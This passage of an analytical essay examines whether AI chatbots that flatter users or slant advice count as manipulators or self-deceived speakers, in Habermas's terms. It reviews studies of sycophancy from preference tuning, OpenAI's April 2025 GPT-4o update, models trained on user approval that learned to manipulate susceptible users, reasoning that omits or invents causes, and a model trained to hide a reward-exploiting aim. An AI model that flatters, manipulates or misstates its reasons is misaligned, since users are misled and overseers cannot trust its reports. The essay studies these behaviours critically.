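At β = 1 the tuned model agrees exactly as often as the raters preferred agreement. At smaller β it agrees more often, because tuning raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Nobody in the example wanted a model that agrees with a mistaken client nearly nine times in ten. The raters leaned slightly toward agreement, perhaps without noticing, and the developers wanted good ratings.

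The result also depends on how often the model agreed with the client before tuning. If it did so in only 1% of its answers, the same pressure would raise that to about 7%. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift almost disappears when the untuned model is nearly certain of its answer whatever the user thinks. The ratings can therefore strengthen a habit left by pretraining, but they have little effect where the habit is absent.

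Some systems instead use the reward model after training. They generate several drafts and send the user the one with the highest reward. If half the drafts agree with the client and nothing else affects the score, choosing from three drafts produces an agreeing answer 87.5% of the time, because a correction goes out only when all three drafts correct her. The size of the raters' preference for agreement then makes no difference, so 51% has the same effect as 55%, as long as the reward model has learned the preference.

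### What raters reward

The example assumes that raters lean towards agreement. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found that five AI assistants showed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, in several kinds of free-form task. They also examined the human comparisons that developers use for tuning. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. The assistants are long out of date, but developers still tune models on human comparisons.

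Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor answers that agree with the user. An agreeing answer may feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief, or the rater may hold the same false belief and pick the answer that confirms it. They conjecture, but do not test, that the second effect is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. If they are right, a chatbot's own users are among the worst people to rate its answers.

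Sycophancy moves users further in the direction they already lean, so it doesn't consistently favour one side of a dispute. The same reward model can favour agreement with a user who thinks climate change is a hoax and with one who thinks it is real.

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favours correction. Reward gaps depend on the logarithm of the odds, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of answers, and in each pair one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. In nine pairs raters choose agreement 55% of the time, but in the tenth the agreeing answer is so dangerous that only 10% choose it. Each of the nine pairs adds about 0.2 to the total reward gap in favour of agreement, or 1.8 in all, and the tenth subtracts 2.2, so on average the reward slightly favours correction. Strong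 tuning can still push the model back towards agreement if a few agreeing answers earn exceptionally high rewards.

Shapira and colleagues therefore measured how often reward models tilt toward agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, either as a tentative suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Challenges produced slightly more tilt than suggestions.

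The figure also means that the reward favoured correction on most prompts, so the pressure helped the user there. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of N answers, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Even so, a model fully tuned by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic over the whole set than its less tuned counterpart. The answers in the first test came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what a model would write without those instructions. But the results support the formula's central prediction that the sign of the reward gap determines whether tuning makes a model more or less sycophantic.

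### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, a chatbot that millions of people used. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update of GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. By the company's account, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the 27th staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

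According to OpenAI's notice *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted to make the model's default personality "feel more intuitive and effective". A forum post of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the notice's explanation that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback, which skewed the model towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Disingenuous* normally describes a speaker who knows better, but nothing in the notice shows that the model did.

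In its longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

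The odds rule shows how such a change could reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal alone scores agreement 0.1 points below correction. At β = 0.1, a model that started at 50% would then agree with mistaken users about 27% of the time. Now add a thumbs-up signal that scores agreement 0.3 points above correction, and give each signal half the weight. Agreement now scores 0.1 points higher overall, and the same model agrees about 73% of the time. Neither signal explicitly rewards flattery, and each might look harmless when tested alone. OpenAI similarly reports that each change had looked beneficial individually.

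OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in a comparison test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' approval. The model was sycophantic even though OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

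This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and no published data separate the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the others. It still shows, more firmly than a laboratory result could, that a developer who rewards what users say they like can end up with a model that steers them, against the developer's own written rules.

### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll, Narang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from users simulated by another language model. The settings included therapy-like conversations, help with bookings and questions about politics. The models reliably learned to get good ratings by manipulating and deceiving the users who rewarded such treatment. In one conversation, a model encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take a small dose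 of his drug.

The researchers also varied the share of users who were susceptible. Even when it was only 2%, the model learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users would hide this almost completely. Further safety training and filtering with a second model reduced the manipulation in some settings but made it worse in others, where it sometimes became subtler.

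The models could write out reasoning before they answered, and in these runs the reasoning often presented the harmful answer as the one that would help the user, rather than setting out a plan to exploit them. Williams and colleagues compare this with motivated reasoning in people. Paul, the adviser who always finds a respectable reason to pass over the cheaper fund, seems to do the same. But training also shapes the text of the reasoning, so a justification that accompanies highly rated answers may become more likely even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached them. Finding out whether models can report their biases at all requires a different kind of evidence.

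The experiment used simulated users, so its results may not fully apply to real ones, who may be harder to exploit or may complain afterwards. It does show that training can produce deception without any instruction to deceive, as long as some users reward deception and the model can tell which users they are.

### What slanted answers do to people

A bias in a model's output steers people only if it changes what they think or do. To measure that, researchers have to compare people who use the slanted model with people who use another one, and they usually create the difference by giving the models instructions. Much of the evidence therefore concerns the effect of slanted answers and offers little insight into how a slant arises without instructions.

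Jakesch, Bhat, Buschek and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that suggested text as they typed, which the researchers had set to favour one side. Independent judges found that these participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side. A survey afterwards found that their own opinions had shifted the same way, and that many had not noticed the suggestions were one-sided. The result is more striking because the assistant was a 2023 system that completed sentences and never argued with anyone.

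*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studied models that had no instruction to persuade. The study first asked 18 models to choose between the 2024 presidential candidates, and they favoured the Democratic nominee over the Republican one. The leaning was stronger in versions tuned to follow instructions than in untuned versions, as one would expect if tuning enlarges a slant the models already learned from their training text.

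The researchers then had 935 registered US voters talk about the candidates with one of three models, for five exchanges. The Democratic margin among these voters widened from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Dönmez and Falenska (2025) mention in *I understand your perspective* that the study also found that the voters wanted to talk to the models more. A shift straight after a short conversation may not last until polling day. But nobody had told these models to campaign, so the study comes closer than the others to measuring the effect of a learned bias.

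In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng, Aron and colleagues (2024) used hidden instructions to give models a partisan slant. The 299 participants, Democrats and Republicans, discussed political topics and a budget allocation with a liberal, conservative or unslanted model. Participants who talked to a slanted model moved towards its side, even if they belonged to the opposite party. Those who knew more about AI moved somewhat less, though the correlation was weak.

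Slant is harder for users to recognise in advice about personal conflicts than in politics, because it has no party label. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 widely used models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average. The models also took the user's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The researchers chose the posts for that verdict, which makes the human rate 0%, so the 51% measures how often the models contradict the community, not how much more lenient they are than people in general.

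Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such endorsement. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants who received approving replies were more convinced they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault after approving replies, compared with 75% after disapproving ones.

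The participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more willing to consult the same source again. So the replies that made people less willing to apologise would also have earned the thumbs-up. Cheng and colleagues conclude that tuning on immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. This is an inference, since their experiments didn't train any model, but the GPT-4o episode supports it.

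People did not recognise the flattery and often described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the article, report that participants mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever chatbot they had used. The tone of a conversation therefore doesn't help users judge whether the advice is impartial. In the second experiment, the flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. Telling people that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on them, so such warnings may not protect users.

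The size of these effects depends on the comparison. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. They included no neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from the second chatbot criticising people more than they deserved, especially since the conflicts were ambiguous and some participants may have been in the right. To connect the experiment with ordinary use, the researchers checked that the approving version endorsed users about as often as commercial models do without such instructions.

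### Distortion on instruction

In a bank, the slant might have a more obvious source, because an operator can write an aim into the system message, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first question. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested what models do with such an aim. Each of its 160 scenarios gives a model six facts that bear on someone's decision, three favourable and three adverse. In one condition, the system message only asks for a summary. In the other, it gives the model a role and says what the institution wants. For instance, the model becomes an enrolment specialist whose programme wants more families to join a health plan. No message tells the model to leave anything out or to mislead.

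Across 12 model configurations, models included 99.6% of the adverse facts without the institution's aim and 98.5% with it. With the aim, favourable facts tended to appear earlier in all 12 configurations, significantly so in 11, and all 12 described the facts in terms that suited the institution. In the health-plan example, models described a maximum yearly cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900" and the lack of cover outside the plan's own network as an "emergency safety net". Finance was among the areas with the most distortion, while legal scenarios showed almost none for most models. Models that reasoned before answering were not consistently better.

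Giannouris and colleagues used another language model to judge the wording, and checked its judgements by hand and with a judge from a different model family. Two people compared the summaries in the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest, without knowing which instructions each summary had. They found the summary with the institution's aim more misleading in 56% of judgements on the high-scoring pairs and 14% on the low-scoring pairs. The check is small, and even for the high-scoring pairs, nearly half the judgements did not find that summary more misleading.

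The operator's aim explains why these summaries are slanted, and anyone who can see the system message can read that aim. But nobody told the models to move good news earlier or to write "just" before a price, so they must have learned these techniques in training, probably from the large amount of sales writing in the text they were trained on.

JANUS would also miss the learned bias described at the start of this section. It scores the difference between two summaries by the same model, so a slant present in both cancels out. A model that had learned from the bank's articles could describe the fund too favorably under both neutral instructions and the bank's, and score zero. To find that bias, one would have to compare the neutral summary with the facts or with what careful people write.

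### Persuasion in Habermas's terms

Dönmez and Falenska study persuasion by models using Habermas's theory of communicative action. They took posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and award a mark to any reply that changes their mind. They prompted three models to reply to each political or social post, giving each model one chance to change the poster's view. They compared these replies with the human replies that had earned the mark.

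Their categories come from a survey of social science, not from Habermas. The survey lists nine "social dimensions" of language, among them knowledge, trust, support, similarity and conflict, and an automatic classifier identifies which of them a text expresses. Nearly every model reply expressed trust, often with the phrase in the paper's title, but trust was the second rarest dimension in successful human replies. The models were also less likely than the writers of those replies to convey knowledge or similarity, the two dimensions most clearly associated with a change of mind on the forum. Even so, when crowdworkers compared 100 pairs of replies, the majority judged the GPT-3.5 reply more likely to change the poster's mind in 83% of cases.

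The crowdworkers were guessing about someone else's mind, and the three models were old. Dönmez and Falenska suggest that tuning on human preferences teaches models to mirror the way people communicate, but they compared finished models, so they did not test the effect of tuning. Their best evidence on this is that GPT-3.5's replies matched the social dimensions of the original post more closely than the successful human replies did, while those from Llama 2 and Mistral matched them less closely on average.

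The nine dimensions cannot show whether such a reply seeks understanding or success. "I understand your perspective" may introduce an honest attempt to reach agreement or a technique for lowering someone's guard, and the classifier marks both as trust. In Habermas's terms, the prompt made success the goal, since the model was to change the poster's view whether or not the poster was right. The classifier would also give the same words the same codes whether they came from Ruth, who knows the fund is a bad choice, or Paul, who has persuaded himself that it isn't.

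## Can a model report its own biases?

Ruth and Paul both deny that the bonus affects their advice, but only Ruth knows that the denial is false. A client can ask the bank's chatbot the same question. Researchers have asked many models such questions, and unlike the client, they can rerun a prompt with one detail changed, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with the model's own account.

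Suppose the chatbot has a learned bias towards the bank's fund. When someone asks about its recommendation, it could do one of four things:

1. report the bias accurately ("I tend to favour this bank's products");
2. explain the recommendation without mentioning the bias;
3. deny the bias ("I treat all funds alike");
4. credit the recommendation to something that played no part in it, such as the fund's long history.

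"Report" and "deny" describe the text a model produces. They leave open whether anything behind the text resembles a person's awareness.

A denial alone would not put the model in Paul's position, because Paul has a barrier that keeps out an unwelcome truth. To establish that a model has a similar barrier, a study would have to show that the model had the information, that its account left this information out, and that it did so because the information was unwelcome.

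### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may omit what influenced the answer. Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding biasing cues to prompts, such as attributing one of the possible answers to an authority. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues consistently swayed the models, whose written reasoning never mentioned them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, adds that the models generally rationalised their choices instead.

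Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model's reasoning mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer. Young gives the rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Young then tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Over 41,832 runs, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and was 53.9% for hints that invited sycophancy. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did. The rates also depend on how acknowledgement is classified. Young reports that three automatic classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, and that some of them agreed hardly more often than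 chance on the sycophancy hints.

The result also depends on which text one reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had swayed an open-weight model, and looked for mentions of the hint in both the reasoning and the final answer.

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

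In two-thirds of these cases, a user who sees only the final answer would get no warning. In most of them, the hint appears in the model's reasoning, so it is missing from the answer but available to the model. This is more like Ruth's silence than Paul's. But the study searched for keywords, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model can mention a hint while checking its answer without having reasoned from it. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

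A biased model may have no hidden reason to report. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint works as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences without being mentioned. For illustration, suppose that an argument has ten steps and the hint raises the odds of the hinted answer by 10% at each one. The odds then grow by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, which turns an even chance into 72%. A reader could inspect every step and find nothing worse than a slightly generous judgement. Dana and Loewenstein described biased doctors in much the same way.

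Unlike a hint, a learned bias does not appear in the prompt, so the model cannot quote it. The closest study to the bank's case is about hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added realistic details, such as company names and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, to prompts on which models had seemed fair. Racial and gender differences of up to 12% in interview rates then appeared, both in commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet and in open ones. Models could also infer a candidate's background from a college affiliation and become biased by it, but their written reasoning did not mention this. The bias shrank when the researchers found and neutralised the internal activity that corresponded to race and gender. The models therefore had information that their reasoning left out, though nothing in the result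 suggests that they left it out because it was embarrassing.

### Invented reasons

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, changed models' answers by inserting a sentence into their reasoning. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, on which Einstein almost always appears. The inserted sentence, placed at the start of the reasoning, was an instruction to leave him out, for either a mild reason (propagandists had misused his name) or an extreme one (he was human and the model hated humans). Over 50 such questions, the share of lists that included the expected item fell from more than 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason.

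The researchers next asked why the item was missing. A typical reply about Einstein was that the list favoured a diversity of fields, which had nothing to do with the planted sentence. The models disclosed the planted reason at these rates:

| | Extreme reason | Mild reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Of all the experiments on stated reasons, the one by Hao and colleagues comes closest to showing that models leave unwelcome truths out of their explanations because they are unwelcome. All three models disclosed the respectable reason far more often than the ugly one. The researchers also found that internal activity associated with sycophancy and deception was strong while the models were inventing explanations, but this correlation doesn't show what produced the explanations.

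The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low, because the paper describes the follow-up question inconsistently. In one place the researchers asked it after the item had disappeared, and in another they asked it in all 30,000 cases. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44% of its lists under the mild reason. If the researchers also asked it why it had omitted items it had in fact listed, its true disclosure rate under that reason could be as high as 63%. Under the extreme reason, the same correction would raise the rate only slightly, to 7%.

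The contrast between mild and extreme reasons still has an ordinary explanation. Developers train models not to say that they hate humans, so a model would rarely say so in an answer, whether or not it was true. That training would affect what the model tells the user and wouldn't have to hide anything from the model. In one of the rare admissions, the model wrote that its private reasoning had contained an "unprofessional, emotionally charged instruction" to avoid Einstein, so in that conversation at least, it could still draw on the planted sentence.

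### Disowned stereotypes

The best-known cases of models whose statements don't match their behaviour come from studies of prejudice. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 12 models read short texts in African American English or Standard American English and predicted what the writer was like. In the stricter version, the two texts meant the same thing, so only the dialect could explain a difference. No prompt mentioned race. GPT-4's strongest associations with the African American English texts were *suspicious*, *aggressive*, *loud*, *rude* and *ignorant*. When the researchers asked it directly about African Americans, the top words were *passionate*, *intelligent*, *ambitious*, *artistic* and *brilliant*. In hypothetical decisions, the models also gave speakers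 of the dialect less prestigious jobs and sentenced them to death more often.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback teaches models "to superficially conceal the racism that they maintain on a deeper level". But RoBERTa and T5, two older models that had no such training, also described African Americans more favourably than any recorded human sample had, while associating African American English with traits worse than any recorded human stereotype. Concealment learned from raters can't explain the gap in those two models. In GPT-4, feedback training may have changed the answers to questions about African Americans without changing the associations with the dialect. The researchers also didn't ask the models whether they were prejudiced, so the favourable adjectives are not denials of bias.

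How strongly a model shows the prejudice depends partly on the format of the test. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate texts in the two dialects either separately or together, and found more bias when the texts were rated together.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found a similar split in eight models that had gone through feedback training. On questions that didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. The researchers then gave the models lists of words and told them to write one of two names or groups next to each. With Julia and Ben as the names and weddings and offices as the subjects, the score is

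bias = (share of Julia's words about weddings) + (share of Ben's words about offices) − 1

Random sorting scores about 0 and complete stereotyping scores 1. If three of Julia's seven words and six of Ben's seven fit the stereotype, the score is 0.29. In one list of pleasant and unpleasant words, GPT-4 scored 1 by writing "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. In another test, the models had to assign roles to two people, such as choosing which of a white and a Black candidate would be the executive and which the secretary. On each test, the models showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

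Bai and colleagues explicitly decline to speculate about the mechanism, and their tests give little basis for speculation. The benchmark let GPT-4 answer that it couldn't tell, while the word test required it to choose. A person who knew the stereotypes but rejected them might sort the words the same way if made to choose. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such biases as associations learned from regularities in the environment, not as deep-seated prejudice. On that view, the two tests measure different things, and no barrier is needed to explain why their results differ.

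*Could you be wrong* (2025) adds evidence against a fixed barrier to self-report. When ChatGPT was given the same kind of word task and then prompted to reconsider, it immediately pointed out the bias in its own associations. It conceded more easily than Paul would have. This may be weaker evidence than it seems, because a sycophantic model might also confess to a bias after producing a balanced list. Ruling that out would require showing that the model confesses more often when its list is biased.

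### Forecasts of the model's own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well models can predict their own behaviour. They ran 12 model configurations, including ones based on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, through nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, demographic bias and lying under pressure. In the sycophancy test, for example, they recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, separately for each school or university subject. They then asked the model to predict these rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

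| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model and questions, but about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

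A model's statements about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its statements about AI in general did. Larger and newer models were better at predicting how assistants behave, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give way to pushback 0% of the time in every subject, although it did give way. Where a high rate would be harmful, models estimated their own rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, as 0.15 lower on average than a generic agent's. The residents in the survey that Gross cites seem to have made a similar exception for themselves.

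Blandfort and Pawar found little sign that this slant hides accurate self-knowledge. They tried a list experiment, which lets someone admit to an embarrassing fact by saying how many statements on a list are true without saying which. It revealed nothing where direct questions had failed. Asking models which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour worked better, with a correlation of 0.22. Blandfort and Pawar think this reflects general knowledge of AI assistants, which the models could express more easily when they didn't have to state an incriminating number about themselves.

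### Habits that models can describe

Models can sometimes describe their own learned behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models further on examples of a behaviour, and the models could then describe it without having been trained to do so. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports this result and finds that an extremely small adjustment to a model is enough to produce the effect. Adding a single fixed pattern to the model's internal activity reproduced the effect in full.

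Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tracked models' self-descriptions as training changed their behaviour and then changed it back. Training a model on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers did this to versions of GPT-4.1, then reversed it with further training. The misbehaving versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and repaired models did. The prompts contained no examples of the models' own behaviour, so the models couldn't have based their ratings on their earlier replies.

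These results are compatible with the poor forecasts that Blandfort and Pawar collected. A model may detect that it has become more harmful overall without being able to tell on which subjects it defers to users. A bank's chatbot would probably have more trouble describing a slant it absorbed from sales articles during pretraining than a habit researchers had just added, because no earlier version of the model lacks the slant.

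It is also unclear how much awareness an accurate description involves. If one small change produces both the habit and the description, the description may be another effect of the same training, not the result of self-examination. That would hardly matter to a client as long as the description was reliable. It might matter to Habermas, because he asks whether a speaker knows that he is after a result. An adviser with no such aim, like Ines with her outdated table, could still accurately say "I tend to favour the bank's fund".

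### Which internal states reach words

Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), call a model's statement about itself introspective if it is accurate and partly caused by the state it describes. They found that a model could correctly report its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this is introspection. Models generally reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the setting was. A different model that read the same text could guess just as well. Introspection should let a model judge itself better than another model can, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Binder and colleagues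 trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and that it did so better than a second model trained on the same record of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements of grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than those of other models.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoided the outsider problem by changing the model's internal activity directly. He recorded the pattern that text in capital letters produces in a Claude model, added it while the model was processing an unrelated question, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

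Another of his experiments bears more directly on sincere falsehood. He put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and when he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When he repeated the test but first added the pattern that represents "bread" to the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. So a model's account of its intentions can depend on its internal states and still be wrong.

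Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that detecting an injection may show only that a model registers something unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody directly altered its internal activity. Four open-weight models often mistook these trials for injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so his results may be more robust than theirs.

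In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for the internal states that a model can put into words. For every word in a Claude model's vocabulary, they identified the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. Only a few dozen of these patterns are strongly active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but they largely determine what it reports. When the researchers swapped one concept for another within this small part of the model's activity, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they made the swap in the rest of its activity.

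Much of what a model does bypasses the concepts it can put into words. In one test, a model had to continue a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in the right place, but no character count appeared among these concepts. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. After they replaced the forties with the sixties among these concepts, it answered 65, but the replacement didn't change where it broke its lines.

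A learned bias could work like line-breaking. The chatbot would then favour the bank's fund without the preference ever taking a form it could state, and its silence would require neither motive nor repression. But the line-length test shows that a model can put such information into words when asked, which Paul's defences would prevent. Whether a model could do the same when asked about a bias is unknown, and counting characters is much simpler than noticing a slant in one's advice.

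Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its verbalizable states even when it was asked for 17 times 23, and never appeared in those of a comparison model without the hidden aim. The model had the information in a form it could have stated, but kept it out of its answers. Because it was trained to conceal its aim, the case shows that a model can withhold such information, not that a model would do so without that training.

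### How training could produce a barrier

Ordinary training might do something similar unintentionally. Raters who prefer agreement may also prefer an assistant that calls itself impartial to one that admits a slant. Tuning could amplify even a slight preference of this kind, as it can with agreement, until the model usually called itself impartial whether or not it was. The model would then give flattering answers partly because the truth was unwelcome, though it would be the raters who disliked it. No study described above tests this.

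One could test this by comparing a model before and after such tuning, using Gurnee and colleagues' method to see which words become available when someone asks about a known bias. If words for the bias appeared inside the tuned model while its answer denied the bias, the model would be withholding something, as Ruth does. If the words appeared when the question was about another assistant with the same habit but not when it was about the model itself, the case would most closely match Paul's, particularly if the untuned model showed no such difference. If the words never appeared, the model would have simply learned to produce the denial, and there would be no knowledge of the bias for a barrier to block.

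## Is the model a manipulator, a self-deceived speaker or neither?

The bank's slanted chatbot keeps up the appearance of an open conversation, but this is the only one of Habermas's conditions for manipulation and unconscious deception that it clearly meets. It is less clear whether the chatbot acts for success, and whether it could know that it does, or hide this from itself.

### The conditions applied

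It is hard to tell from outside whether the chatbot has an aim. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a test by Kenton and colleagues, who roughly count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions influenced the world differently. Paul passes because he would eventually stop arguing for the fund if the bank stopped paying the bonus. The chatbot's parameters stop changing when training ends, so it would recommend the fund just as often if every client ignored its advice.

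The training procedure does better on this test than the chatbot does. If raters had preferred corrections to agreement, tuning would have produced a model that corrects people. Flattery therefore has something like an aim behind it, but the aim belongs to the training procedure. A slant copied from sponsored articles has no such aim, because pretraining rewards good predictions of text, regardless of what any client decides. But some models adapt within a conversation. A model that tries a second argument when the user rejects the first, and then a third, passes the test for as long as the conversation lasts. So flattery meets the condition by analogy, a copied slant doesn't meet it at all, and a model that pursues a result through a conversation may meet it literally.

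The chatbot appears to seek understanding. It says that the fund suits the client best, gives reasons and invites questions. Users respond as if it does, as when participants in the experiments on flattery called the approving chatbot fair or honest.

Manipulation also requires knowledge. The chatbot would need to have information that its advice misleads and give the advice anyway. Models sometimes mention an influence in their reasoning and leave it out of the answer, so they can have such information without passing it on. None of the studies described so far shows a model doing this with a slant it absorbed from ordinary text.

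Habermas's condition for self-deception concerns the speaker's own aim. If the chatbot says "I treat all funds alike," the statement is false, but it is about the chatbot's habits and so doesn't meet this condition. "I'm not trying to sell you anything" is about its aim, and is true if it has none. A model with no aim can't deceive itself about having one, however badly it describes its habits. If we grant it an aim by analogy, the second assurance becomes false by analogy too, but self-deception also requires something that keeps the truth from the model, and there is little evidence of such a barrier.

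A trained language model has none of the inner disturbance in Habermas's 1981 version of systematically distorted communication. Developers do train models on conflicting reward signals, as OpenAI did with its primary signal and users' thumbs-up, but the result is a numerical compromise between the two. Nothing in that compromise corresponds to what happened to Clara, who stopped admitting her wishes because they had once been dangerous.

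An ordinary learned bias therefore fits neither category. Manipulation requires knowledge that the model lacks, and systematically distorted communication fails at an earlier step, because the model has no aim. The model resembles Paul mostly from the client's side, since she hears the same friendly, false assurance.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, answers "neither" with a shorter argument. He holds that someone can make a commitment only within a practice where others can challenge him, punish him and stop taking his word. On his account, language models are not in that position. People judge whether a model's output is correct and are responsible for using it, and greater capability does not change this. In response to research on introspection, he argues that an accurate self-report shows a causal link between a state and a sentence, but not that the model answers for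 the sentence. If he is right, a chatbot can never be insincere, because it never vouches for anything.

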